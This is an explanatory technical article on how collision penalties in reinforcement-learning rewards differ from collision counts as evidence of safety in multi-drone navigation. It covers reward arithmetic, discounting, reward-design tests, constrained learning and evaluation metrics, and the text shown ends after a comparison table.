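# Collision penalties and collision counts as measures of safety in learned multi-drone navigation

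## How groups of drones learn to navigate, and where collisions enter

Multi-drone navigation is the problem of flying several drones through the same air, each to its own goal, without any of them hitting another. Engineers can compute the flight paths in advance or use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program flies simulated drones, scores the result at every moment, and adjusts the drones' controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The learned controller, called a policy, is in practice a neural network that turns what a drone senses into its next command.

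During training, each collision lowers the drones' score. After training, researchers count collisions in test flights and offer the count as evidence of safety. A claim such as "the drones learned to avoid collisions" can be based on either the training penalty or the test count.

### Central planning and decentralised control

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) set the task in a simulated room ten metres long, wide and high. Each quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) must reach its assigned position in a formation without touching the ground or another drone. In some scenarios all the drones share one goal point, and in others two groups have to fly through each other to swap places.

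A drone in this set-up receives its position relative to its goal, its velocity, its orientation and its rate of turn. It also receives the relative position and velocity of a fixed number of neighbours, six in the main experiments, even when the group has 128 members. It does not receive its neighbours' goals, so the policy has to infer from position and velocity alone whether the drone ahead will carry on or turn away.

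A central planner has a much easier task because it knows every start, goal and obstacle in advance and can resolve every conflict before takeoff. In *Downwash-Aware Trajectory Planning for Large Quadrotor Teams* (2017), a planner computed paths for 32 small quadrotors that had to leave a grid, pass through a wall with three holes and form the letters "USC". It found a first set of smooth paths in three seconds and finished refining them after 19 seconds, and the researchers uploaded the paths before takeoff. Such plans are rigid, however. *Holodeck* (2021), a design for 3D displays made of tiny flying lights, explains that offline planning of this kind assumes a static scene, known obstacles and drones that do not fail. An unexpected obstacle, such as a bird, would require a new plan.

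Under decentralised control, each drone works out its own commands in flight from its own observations, with no overview of the whole group. This suits changing surroundings and large groups, but the paths aren't planned in advance, so nobody can inspect them before the flight.

Decentralised control does not have to involve learning, though. Batra and colleagues compared their learned policy with a conventional method in which each drone computes a safe region around itself and stays inside it. In tests with eight real drones, the conventional method flew longer routes and reached a top speed of 1 metre per second, compared with 4 for the learned policy. But they acknowledge that conventional methods of this kind guarantee collision-free paths, although the drones fly cautiously and occasionally deadlock. Their own policy has no such guarantee, so the evidence that it is safe has to come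 from measurement.

### Which drones use learned navigation

The best-documented case is racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing policies entirely in simulation, then flew them on real 220-gram quadrotors, up to four at once and at up to 22 metres per second. They also raced the quadrotors against a five-time Swiss champion. The races took place in a hall where 42 motion-capture cameras supplied the position and velocity of every competitor.

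Drone shows use conventional planning. Skybrush, which makes drone show software, says that each drone flies a pre-programmed path without communicating with the others, and that its software calculates collision-free transitions when the designer builds the show. Practice may vary, since Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* describes show drones that share data with their neighbours and carry proximity sensors. Engineers still write a flight path for each of these drones in advance, and the article describes drones that adapt by themselves as a future prospect.

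Delivery companies also mostly describe planning. According to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*, the company's drones follow a predetermined flight plan, use a traffic management system to share the air with other operators' drones, and detect crewed aircraft by the position signals they broadcast. Wing and a competitor, Flytrex, exchange their intended routes and adjust them automatically. Zipline reserves a route for each aircraft before launch. CANSO, the trade body for air navigation services, counts about 15 companies in the United States that now offer around 5,000 flights a day within a shared framework for preventing route conflicts.

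Some delivery drones use machine learning, which the companies describe as a tool for perception. Zipline trained a deep learning model to detect other aircraft by sound and, according to sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023), tested it in tens of thousands of encounters with aircraft flown by hired pilots. Amazon uses machine learning to recognise people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft in camera images, but does not disclose how the evasive manoeuvre is then chosen. Wing does not disclose whether its navigation uses learning.

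It is less clear how drones used for inspection navigate. Skydio, which makes inspection drones, uses a cloud service with priority rules to keep several of its X10 aircraft apart, so that one yields while another proceeds. Its slides for the 2021 Hot Chips conference describe motion planning as one large optimisation over more than 50 objectives, with eight deep learning models also running in flight. Skydio has separately trained a neural network to pilot a single drone, using its conventional planner as the teacher. None of this establishes what steers the aircraft it sells today.

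The public collision figures for learned navigation among several drones therefore come from research groups, and mostly from simulation.

### One turn of the training loop

Drones train in episodes, which are trial flights that begin at a start position and can end at the goal, at a collision or at a time limit. Research groups differ on whether a collision ends the episode. Geles and colleagues end the race for a drone that crashes, but they let drones continue after one in ten contacts with each other, since real drones sometimes survive a bump. Batra and colleagues let drones keep flying after a collision.

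The simulator in the Batra set-up starts each episode by placing the drones near the middle of the room, at random angles and speeds. It then repeats the same sequence of steps a hundred times per simulated second.

The simulator adds noise to each drone's observation because real sensors are noisy. The policy network takes in the noisy observation and returns the centre of a bell curve for the thrust of each of the four motors. The training program then draws the command, which is four thrust values, from these curves. This randomness lets the drone try new actions.

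The simulator then calculates how those thrusts move the drone over the next hundredth of a second, allowing for gravity, mass and motor lag. If two drones touch, it gives them a random shove and twist in opposite directions, without calculating which propeller struck what. Huang, Batra and colleagues (2023) concede in *QuadSwarm*, their description of the simulator, that its collision models are simple, but argue that they are good enough to train successful policies. This is a weaker claim than saying the models can predict what would happen in a real crash.

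Next comes the reward, the score for that single time step. In simplified form, the reward of Batra and colleagues is

$$r_t = -0.01\,\|p_t\| \;-\; 5\,c_t \;+\; \text{other terms}$$

where $\|p_t\|$ is the distance to the goal in metres and $c_t$ is 1 if the simulator has just registered a new collision and 0 otherwise. A drone one metre from its goal scores −0.01 for the step, or −5.01 if it has just hit a neighbour. The other terms discourage close approaches, spinning, tilting and heavy use of the motors.

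Single steps matter less than the flight as a whole, so the learning algorithm works with the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. Batra and colleagues set it to 0.99 and apply it at every step, with a hundred steps in a second. A reward one second ahead therefore keeps about 37 percent of its weight ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A reward five seconds ahead keeps less than one percent, so a collision that far off hardly affects what the policy learns to do now.

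In the last step, the algorithm updates the policy. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from the current situation. The algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make a command more likely in similar situations if it led to a better return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return was worse. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that both Batra and Geles used, keeps each shift small so that one lucky or unlucky flight does not ruin the policy. The drones then fly again with the updated policy.

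The policy learns to avoid other drones without anyone writing an avoidance rule, only because commands that led to collisions led to poor returns. Some of this learning happens even without a collision penalty, since a collision can knock a drone off course and leave it further from its goal. Huang and colleagues add a collision term because it gives the policy information beyond these effects. Geles and colleagues needed 200 million simulated steps to train their policy, which took about 27 hours on one graphics card.

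### Training together, flying separately

A simulator contains the exact state of every drone, which no drone will have in flight. The usual way to use this information is centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato (2024) interprets the term broadly in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. Training may use any information, including the other drones' policies, as long as each drone then acts on its own observations. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the term.

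The extra information most often goes to the critic. Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated drones (also called UAVs, or uncrewed aerial vehicles) to cross mazes without communicating. Their critic received the combined observations of both drones, while each policy received only its own drone's last 16 observations. The drones do not need the critic in flight because it only helps to train the policy, so it is "removed or ignored at execution time" (in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Batra and colleagues gave their critic no extra information, only the same local neighbourhood that the policy used.

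"Decentralised" refers to the information used to choose each drone's commands, not to where the sensors or computers are. The real drones of Batra and colleagues ran their policies on board, but an external motion-capture system supplied their positions and those of their neighbours. In the Zurich races, a single desktop computer ran the policies for all the autonomous drones, each on its own observations. Neither set-up would work over a street without changes.

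### The penalty and the count

A collision penalty is a training signal. It acts on the policy's parameters, during training, in whatever situations the training happened to include. Such terms are common in current work. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) a collision term is one of five parts of the reward. The reward in *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026) includes a penalty for contact between drones and a milder one for flying too close. (The reward is not the only tool. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator, also lets researchers wrap the policy in a safety filter, a separate module that overrides dangerous commands.)

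A collision count is an evaluation measure. Researchers fix the policy, fly it under stated conditions, and record the collisions. Batra and colleagues report collisions per minute per drone. Su and Aouf report the share of episodes with at least one collision. Geles and colleagues report the fraction of the race a drone completes before crashing.

So the penalty tells a reader what training pushed the policy towards, and the count tells them what the policy did. The scaling experiment of Batra and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. They trained a policy with eight drones and then flew it, unchanged, in larger groups:

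| Drones in the group | Collisions per minute per drone, no further training | After 200 million more training steps at that group size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 5.36 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 8.63 | 1.37 |

In the column without further training, the collision count rises more than 250-fold, from 0.02 with eight drones to 5.36 with 64. The policy and the collision penalty used to train it are the same in every row. The count rose because the additional drones created situations that the policy's training had not covered. Someone who read only the reward function could not tell which of these counts to expect.

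These numbers also come from the simulated policy. The real drones used a much smaller network, with 16 and 8 neurons in layers where the simulated version had 256, because their processors could not run a larger one. The numbers therefore don't measure collisions under the smaller network, even if the same reward trained both.

A low collision count can mislead unless it is reported with a success rate, because a drone that barely moves hits very little. Su and Aouf tested a reduced version of their system, without the component that adapts the policy to the local shape of the maze. In a maze that neither version had seen in training, the reduced version had a collision in 5 percent of episodes and the full system in 10 percent. But both of the reduced version's drones reached their goals in only 25 percent of episodes, and on average they ended 17.6 metres away from them. With the full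 system, both drones reached their goals in 75 percent of episodes. Each version was tested in only 20 episodes, so the difference in collision rates amounts to a single episode.

In the same study, the collision rate was never part of the reward, but it helped determine how long the policy trained in each maze. Su and Aouf trained the policy in stages, from easier mazes to harder ones, and it could move on only when its success rate was high enough and its collision rate low enough. The collision limit in the fourth maze was 40 percent, and the final evaluation found collisions in exactly 40 percent of episodes. A collision rate is weaker evidence of safety when training has already used it as a pass mark. The 10 percent collision rate in the unseen maze does not have this problem, because no stage of training depended on it.

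## Reading the reward function: what the collision penalty trades against progress

Training adds the collision penalty to the other terms in the reward, so enough progress can offset a collision. If a shortcut gains 1 point of progress and a collision subtracts 5, taking the shortcut raises the expected reward as long as the risk of a collision is below 20 percent. Anyone who has the coefficients can calculate such thresholds before the first test flight. The thresholds show which collision risks the reward encourages, but they don't predict the collision rate, which also depends on how well the policy learned and where it flies.

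### The forms a penalty takes

The simplest form is a one-off charge for the event:

$$r^{\text{col}}_t = -C\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ marks a new collision, as before, and $C$ is the collision penalty. Batra and colleagues set $C$ to 5. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), which trains a swarm of robots to explore without a set destination, uses a penalty of 10.

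The definition of $c_t$ matters as much as the size of $C$. Batra and colleagues penalize only the first step of contact, so two drones that stay tangled for a second receive the same penalty as two that brush past each other. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) penalizes a simulated robot arm for every step it spends inside an obstacle. Neither penalty depends on how hard the impact is. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated cars a penalty, before overall weighting, of $-(0.5 + 0.5\,v/v_{\max})$, where $v$ is the speed at impact, so a policy that can no longer avoid a crash can still reduce its penalty by braking.

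Some designs also end the episode at the collision. The drone then loses whatever it would have scored afterwards, and the crash changes its return, counted from that moment, by

$$\Delta G = -C - V$$

where $V$ is the return it would have collected by flying on. If the ordinary step rewards are mostly positive, so is $V$, and ending the episode makes a crash more expensive. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026) relies on this in a test with four disc-shaped robots in a three-metre arena: when two of them touch, the episode stops and the team forfeits its future reward. If the step rewards are mostly negative, ending the episode spares the drone further losses and makes a crash cheaper. Once $V$ falls below $-C$, crashing raises the return. A reader should therefore check the sign of the ordinary step reward before looking at the size of the penalty.

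A proximity penalty starts to act before contact. Batra and colleagues use

$$r^{\text{prox}}_t = -k \sum_j \max\!\left(1 - \frac{d_{ij}}{d_{\text{prox}}},\, 0\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of drone $i$ and a visible neighbour $j$, and $d_{\text{prox}}$ is twice the size of a drone's frame. The penalty is zero beyond $d_{\text{prox}}$ and grows in a straight line inside it. Su and Aouf use two warning distances, so that the penalty grows faster once a drone has crossed the inner one.

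Distance alone treats a neighbour that is flying away like one that is approaching. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, a navigation system for teams of very small quadrotors, also take speed into account. For each pair of drones they calculate

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(a_i + a_j)(d_{ij} - D_s)} \;-\; v_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the drones' maximum accelerations, $D_s$ is the separation they must keep, and $v_{ij}$ is the speed at which they are closing. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two could still brake in time, so a negative $h_{ij}$ means that braking alone will no longer preserve the separation. When a safety condition built on $h_{ij}$ is about to fail, the training program switches off the reward terms for saving energy and flying smoothly. A hard evasive turn then costs the drone nothing extra.

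Finally, a penalty can fall on the whole team. The reward of Su and Aouf is

$$r_t = r^{\text{team}}_t + \sum_i r^i_t$$

where the individual terms $r^i_t$ contain each drone's own collision and proximity penalties, and the team term contains a further penalty for any collision. A shared penalty gives a drone a reason to make room for its partner. It also charges a drone for a crash in which it had no part, which makes it harder for the learning algorithm to work out whose command was at fault. *Visual Swarm Navigation* scores each robot individually for this reason.

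Su and Aouf's team term also deducts points when one drone arrives later than the other. This conflicts with the collision penalty, because a drone that waits for its partner to clear a corridor will tend to arrive late. The weights determine which penalty has more effect, but Su and Aouf publish the formulas without them.

### Pricing a collision

Batra and colleagues publish their reward function. It subtracts 5 for a collision and 1 per second for each metre of distance from the goal. It also subtracts up to 10 per second for closeness to each neighbour, though the full rate would apply only if the two drones' centres coincided. With 100 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the function scores some representative events as follows.

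| Event | Plain sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A collision now | −5 | −5 |
| A collision three seconds ahead | −5 | −0.25 |
| Flying 0.4 m closer to the goal for 15 seconds | +6 | +0.4 |
| Two seconds at three quarters of the proximity distance from one neighbour | −5 | −2.2 |

The learning algorithm maximises the discounted sum of rewards, while the plain, undiscounted sum is the score for the whole flight. If hitting another drone lets a drone stay 0.4 metres closer to its goal for 15 seconds of a 16-second episode, its plain sum is higher than if it had avoided the collision, because the gain of $0.4 \times 1 \times 15 = 6$ exceeds the collision penalty of 5.

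With discounting, the same gain is worth only 0.4, because the later seconds hardly count. It would justify an immediate collision risk of at most 8 percent. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later collisions. If a collision is sure to happen in three seconds, its discounted penalty is $5 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.25$, less than the 0.4 gained by staying closer from now on. The penalty and the gain are equal when the collision is about two and a half seconds away.

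How much this matters depends on how quickly the aircraft can get out of the way. The policy can change its command at every step, so it can accept a distant risk and still swerve when the collision is half a second away and the penalty weighs about 3. The real drones in the study reached accelerations of 7 metres per second squared, enough to stop from 4 metres per second in about 0.6 seconds. A heavier aircraft that needs five seconds to avoid a collision would have to act while the penalty weighed 0.03.

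The proximity penalty is steeper than its place in the formula suggests. Three quarters of the proximity distance leaves a gap of roughly half a frame width between two drones, and two seconds there cost as much as a crash ($10 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 5$). In a tight formation, this term probably does more than the collision penalty to keep the drones apart. It can also produce an odd ordering. A drone that waits beside a neighbour for three seconds until a gap opens pays 7.5 by plain addition, while one that pushes through at once and clips the neighbour pays 5 plus a little for closeness. (The real difference is smaller, because a collision also knocks the drone off course and costs it distance.)

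Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, publish all the reward coefficients for a single drone flying among obstacles. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the episode. Reaching the goal also ends the episode but earns no reward. Until then, the drone usually loses points at each step, and there are ten steps a second. The main penalty at each step is 0.01 times the logarithm of the horizontal distance to the goal in metres, with smaller terms for height, excess speed, direction and turning.

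If the logarithm is natural and only the distance term is counted, a drone hovering 20 metres from its goal loses 0.03 per step, or 0.3 per second. Without discounting, its loss matches the collision penalty after about 33 seconds. Whether crashing gives a better return than hovering therefore depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the value that Batra, Su and Hao all use, hovering forever loses 3 in total and is still better than crashing. At 0.999, less than one percent higher, it loses 30, and crashing at once is better.

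### The indifference test and what it found for cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of arithmetic into a set of tests and applied them to 19 publications on learned driving. They studied ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information.

The paper's central test compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a trip in which the vehicle never leaves its parking space. Most people would rank success first, staying parked second, and the crash last, so the test begins by checking whether the crash has a lower return than staying parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

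The next step is to find the success probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

A policy that succeeds more often than $p$ scores better than a parked car, so $1-p$ is the highest crash risk at which the reward still favours driving. Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance, which is easier to compare with human drivers:

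$$\text{distance per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a successful trip}$$

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares nine reward functions with an estimate of how far legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between collisions. Even under the strictest reward function, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

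The same test works on the drone reward of Hong and colleagues. Suppose the goal is 20 metres away, the drone flies at 2 metres per second (about the speed they report), and an episode lasts at most 30 seconds. Counting only the distance term and the collision penalty, without discounting, a successful flight scores about −2, a crash halfway −11.3, and hovering at the start −9. The indifference point is then $p \approx 0.25$, so a policy that crashes in three flights out of four scores as well as one that hovers at the start, even though it collides about once every 17 metres. With a time limit of 10 seconds, hovering scores −3, and the two policies tie when about one flight in nine crashes.

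These figures describe the reward, not the trained policy. The trained drone reached its goal without a collision in 77 to 91 percent of simulated flights, depending on the size of the obstacles. A lenient reward can still produce a careful policy if avoiding obstacles is also the quickest way to the goal. But the test shows that a collision penalty in the reward is not enough to conclude that a policy is careful.

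Knox and colleagues deliberately leave out discounting because they regard the undiscounted sum of rewards as the right standard for a task with a definite end, and the discount factor as an aid to learning. That seems reasonable for judging a reward, but the learning algorithm optimizes the discounted sum. It's safer to run the test with and without discounting and to ask for an explanation if the answers differ.

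They propose six other checks, several of which apply directly to drones:

- *Does the reward include advice on how to behave, as well as measuring outcomes?* This is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy scores best. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. A proximity penalty is usually shaping, unless the separation is itself something the operator wants.
- *Does the trained policy show bad behaviour that the reward pays for?* They found no catastrophic case among the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already tuned such cases away.
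- *Is an outcome missing?* The Batra reward has no term for the severity of an impact.
- *Do two terms charge for the same outcome?* In the Batra reward, a drone in contact pays both the collision penalty and the proximity penalty, so neither coefficient alone gives the price of a crash.
- *Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error?* All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so. *Visual Swarm Navigation* also reports setting its weights in a pilot phase. Such tuning can fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of training conditions, with unknown effects elsewhere.
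- *Is the description complete?* Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

A reader can carry out the other checks only if the paper passes the last one. In the *CMRL* example, with the same coefficients, changing the discount factor alone can change whether a crash increases the return, and changing the time limit moves the indifference point from one crash in nine to three in four.

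### How a badly priced penalty shows in flight

Researchers often say a policy is "reward hacking" when it earns a high return through behaviour that nobody wanted. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the policy is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a flawed reward. Four such flaws are worth checking for in collision penalties, and each leaves different traces in the flight records.

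**Crashing to escape accumulating penalties.** Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path to the goal is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A person would wait, but a learned policy may drive into the obstacle because the penalty for lack of progress keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds the penalty for a crash. They argue that changing the weights can make this rarer but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the reward doesn't penalise the risky actions that precede a collision. Their own reward penalises those actions and doesn't penalise a car for running out of time.

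Hao may have met the same problem with the robot arm. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without a proximity penalty collided in 100 percent of training episodes. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. The published coefficients suggest a reason. The collision penalty is 0.2, which equals the time penalty for only four steps, so until the policy has found the goal and its bonus of 5, it loses the least reward by colliding early.

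In the records, this flaw appears as collisions soon after the start or after a period of waiting. The clearest sign is that flights ending in a crash have higher returns than flights that run out of time. Batra and colleagues avoid the problem by letting drones fly on after a collision, so a crash never stops the negative rewards.

If movement is risky and progress brings little reward, the best available policy may be to hover in place. Su and Aouf evidently expected this, because their training program deducts points when a drone's recent path covers too small an area and temporarily takes control to steer it somewhere new. When they trained a version without recorded examples of successful flights, it collided less than the other reduced versions for most of the training, but its success rate stayed near zero for the first 800 episodes. They attribute both results to overcautious exploration.

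Hovering can also occur right beside the goal. In the *CMRL* reward, the logarithm becomes negative at distances below one metre, which turns the main per-step penalty into a small reward. If the drone must get closer than a metre to count as arrived, it can score more by hovering just outside the arrival distance than by finishing. The trained policy's high success rate suggests that it doesn't do this, but the formula allows it. Hovering shows up as a low collision rate combined with many timeouts and long remaining distances to the goal, so readers can't identify it from a results table that omits timeouts.

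A contact penalty is zero whether the clearance is one millimetre or one metre. If the reward also penalises time, the best path is the shortest one that doesn't touch anything. Hao tested this with an arm that had to reach past two pillars with a radius of 30 millimetres. Policies trained without a proximity penalty passed the pillars with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 millimetres. They reached the goal safely in 92.5 percent of attempts, so an ordinary test would have revealed little wrong. When Hao increased the radius to 55 millimetres, the success rate fell to 9.5 percent.

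A proximity penalty raised the clearance to 47.9 millimetres and kept safe success at 89.4 percent with the widest pillars, but it made the path about 19 percent longer. Unlike in most drone navigation, these policies couldn't observe the pillars and had to learn their usual positions from experience. But the result was much the same when Hao let the policies observe them. Without the proximity penalty, the arm still hit the widest pillars in 83 percent of attempts.

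The 47.9 millimetres is well short of the 80 millimetres at which Hao's penalty begins. The penalty is weak near its outer edge, so the policy gave up some clearance for a shorter path. The distance set in a proximity penalty is therefore not evidence of the distance that drones will keep. A designer who wants two metres of separation has to measure whether the drones keep it, ideally with obstacles or neighbours larger than those in training. Skirting appears in the records as a cluster of closest approaches just outside the distance at which a penalty begins or becomes steep.

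**A slope in the wrong direction.** Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, train a drone to avoid other aircraft even when somebody is falsifying its satellite navigation signals. Their penalty for entering the radius $R$ around another aircraft is, as printed,

$$R_{\text{col}} = -\frac{d}{R} \qquad \text{if } d \le R$$

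where $d$ is the distance to its centre. At the edge of the radius this gives −1, and at the centre it gives 0. The penalty shrinks as the drone gets closer. A second term, for a zone just outside the radius, has the same fault if one reads its bars as a distance: it is −0.3 at the outer edge and improves on the way in.

Entering the radius is still penalised, so a policy could learn to stay out. But once inside, a drone would be penalised less for continuing to the centre than for lingering near the edge. The most likely explanation may be a misprint, with $-(1 - d/R)$ in the code, but confirming this would require checking the code. The difference matters because Panda and colleagues use the total reward per episode as one of their measures of performance. If the program matches the printed formula, a high total does not indicate safe separation. Evaluating every distance-based term at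 three points (outside the threshold, just inside it, and at contact) takes a few minutes and catches this kind of error.

### Is a larger penalty enough?

If the reward function lets a drone gain more from progress than it loses by crashing, a sensible first repair is to raise the collision penalty until no amount of progress can outweigh it. The size of the penalty clearly matters, since *Visual Swarm Navigation* reports that relaxing its collision penalty "reliably resulted in reckless exploration".

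Hao tested the reply directly by raising the penalty 25-fold and 50-fold in the reward without a proximity term.

| Penalty per step of contact | Proximity penalty | Mean clearance (mm) | Safe success, training size | Safe success, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 9.6 | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | no | 9.9 | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | no | 17.3 | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | yes | 47.9 | 94.3% | 89.4% |

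The 50-fold increase reduced collisions with pillars of the training size from 6.5 to 1.0 percent of attempts, so it would have looked successful in a test that used only those pillars. But it improved the margin only slightly and unreliably. Of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, two produced a policy that succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars. With the proximity penalty, all 30 runs did. Hao fully tested only these two larger values and doesn't rule out that an even larger one would work. But the increase failed because the penalty, however large, doesn't vary with distance outside the obstacle.

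A larger penalty also does little to offset discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 steps per second, multiplying the penalty by ten lets a collision be 2.3 seconds further away and still carry the same weight, since $0.99^{229} \approx 0.1$. In the Batra reward, this would raise the discounted penalty for a collision five seconds ahead from 0.03 to 0.33. Keeping the original penalty and raising the discount factor to 0.999 would bring that value to about 3, although longer horizons generally make learning harder.

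The other difficulty is that early in training almost every movement ends in a collision. If the penalty is very large at that stage, the policy may learn to stay still and never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues discuss this as the main argument for lenient penalties. They suggest starting from a policy that can already move competently, or starting with a small penalty and increasing it to its proper value as the policy improves. For drones, I would add only that papers should report both the final penalty and the schedule used to reach it, because both are part of the specification.

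Nor can any penalty teach a policy about situations that its training never produced, such as the larger groups in Batra's tests.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning takes collisions out of the reward and gives them an account of their own. The designer defines a cost, for example 1 for each collision, and sets a limit $d$ on its average per flight. The training problem becomes

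$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C$ its expected total cost. An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning, looking only at the return, picks the first policy. Under the constraint, only the second is allowed.

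The usual way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, a variable price $\lambda$ that the training program adjusts as it goes. The program maximises $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$ and, after each batch of flights, updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the drones collided more often than the limit allows, the price goes up; if they collided less often, it goes down. Suppose that a certain command brings 3 points more reward than expected and 0.8 more cost. At $\lambda = 2$ its net value is $3 - 2 \times 0.8 = 1.4$, and training makes the command more likely. If collisions stay above the limit and $\lambda$ rises to 4, the net value becomes −0.2, and training makes the same command less likely.

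*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies this method to a drone flying among obstacles. Its cost has one term for collisions and serious boundary violations, and another that grows as the drone moves further inside a safe distance.

This method lets designers state how many collisions they will tolerate instead of guessing how many metres of progress a collision is worth. If the reward for speed is doubled, the multiplier can rise to compensate, whereas a fixed penalty would lose half its relative weight. The method also automates the gradual increase in the penalty that Knox and colleagues recommend, and it produces a separate record of collisions that readers can inspect.

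At any point in training, though, the policy is still learning from an ordinary penalty of size $\lambda$. A cost that counts only contact, like a collision penalty, does not change with distance from the obstacle until the drone hits it. As Hao points out, the constraint accounts for clearance only if the designer includes clearance in the cost.

The more serious limitation is that the constraint applies to an average. With a limit of 0.01 collisions per flight, a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day can have ten collisions a day and comply. The average also does not show how the collisions are distributed. A policy that crashes at random in one of every hundred flights meets the limit. So does a policy that never crashes in light traffic but crashes every time it meets a particular kind of crossing, if such crossings make up one percent of the training flights.

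Adding a cost for closeness creates another loophole within each flight. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that a limit on cumulative cost can permit local violations, so a drone that keeps its distance for most of the flight can still make one very close pass. The paper instead uses a constraint that gives most weight to the worst moments of a flight. Discounting can also weaken the limit. If the program discounts costs at 0.99 per step, a collision three seconds into the flight counts as 0.05, and a limit of 0.01 would allow one in every five flights.

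The multiplier reacts only after the drones have exceeded the limit, so the cost can overshoot and then swing back and forth. A policy saved at the wrong point in such a swing may violate a constraint that training satisfied on average. The relevant measure is therefore the cost of the final, fixed policy in new flights.

If the collision limit is set to zero, the penalty weight can rise but never fall, because measured collisions can't go below zero. This makes training unstable. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) addresses the instability by reformulating the problem for teams of robots that must not violate any constraint. In simulation, the method was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed about as well as those that put performance first and broke the safety constraints. It also worked on real Crazyflie drones,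 the same small quadrotors that Batra and colleagues used. Training aimed for zero violations, but the evidence that a policy came close is still a safety rate from test runs.

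## Counting collisions: the event, the unit and the uncertainty

A collision rate is a count of events divided by an amount of flying. To judge one, a reader needs to know what the researchers counted, what they divided by and how many flights they made. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, offer a useful example, because they define their measures and test a learned policy against two alternatives. (The paper is separate from the same group's description of the QuadSwarm simulator.)

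### A collision rate of 3 percent

The study adds fixed obstacles to the set-up of Batra and colleagues. The simulator divides the middle of a ten-metre room into 64 one-metre squares and puts floor-to-ceiling columns in some of them. In the main setting, columns 0.6 metres wide occupy 20 percent of the squares, and eight drones, each 10 centimetres across, fly among them. The drones either share one goal or each have a random goal.

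Each drone observes two neighbours instead of six and also receives nine distances to the nearest obstacle, measured on a small grid around it. The reward adds a penalty for hitting an obstacle.

A collision typically lasts only one or two of the 1,500 steps in an episode, so it is a weak signal to learn from. The training program therefore saves the situation 1.5 seconds before each collision and starts some later episodes from there. Without these replays, the collision rate rose from 0.05 to 0.12. When the researchers also removed the part of the network that weighs neighbours against obstacles, it rose to 0.20.

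The paper defines success rate as the share of drones that reach the goal without a collision, and collision rate as the share that hit another drone or an obstacle at least once during the episode. It compares the policy with safety barrier certificates, a conventional method that calculates a safe acceleration at every moment, and with GLAS, a network that imitates a central planner and has an added safety module.

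| Method | Success rate | Collision rate | Distance flown (m) | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificates | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 21 |
| Learned policy | 0.97 | 0.03 | 5.3 | 5 |
| GLAS | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.4 (flat paths only) | 15 |

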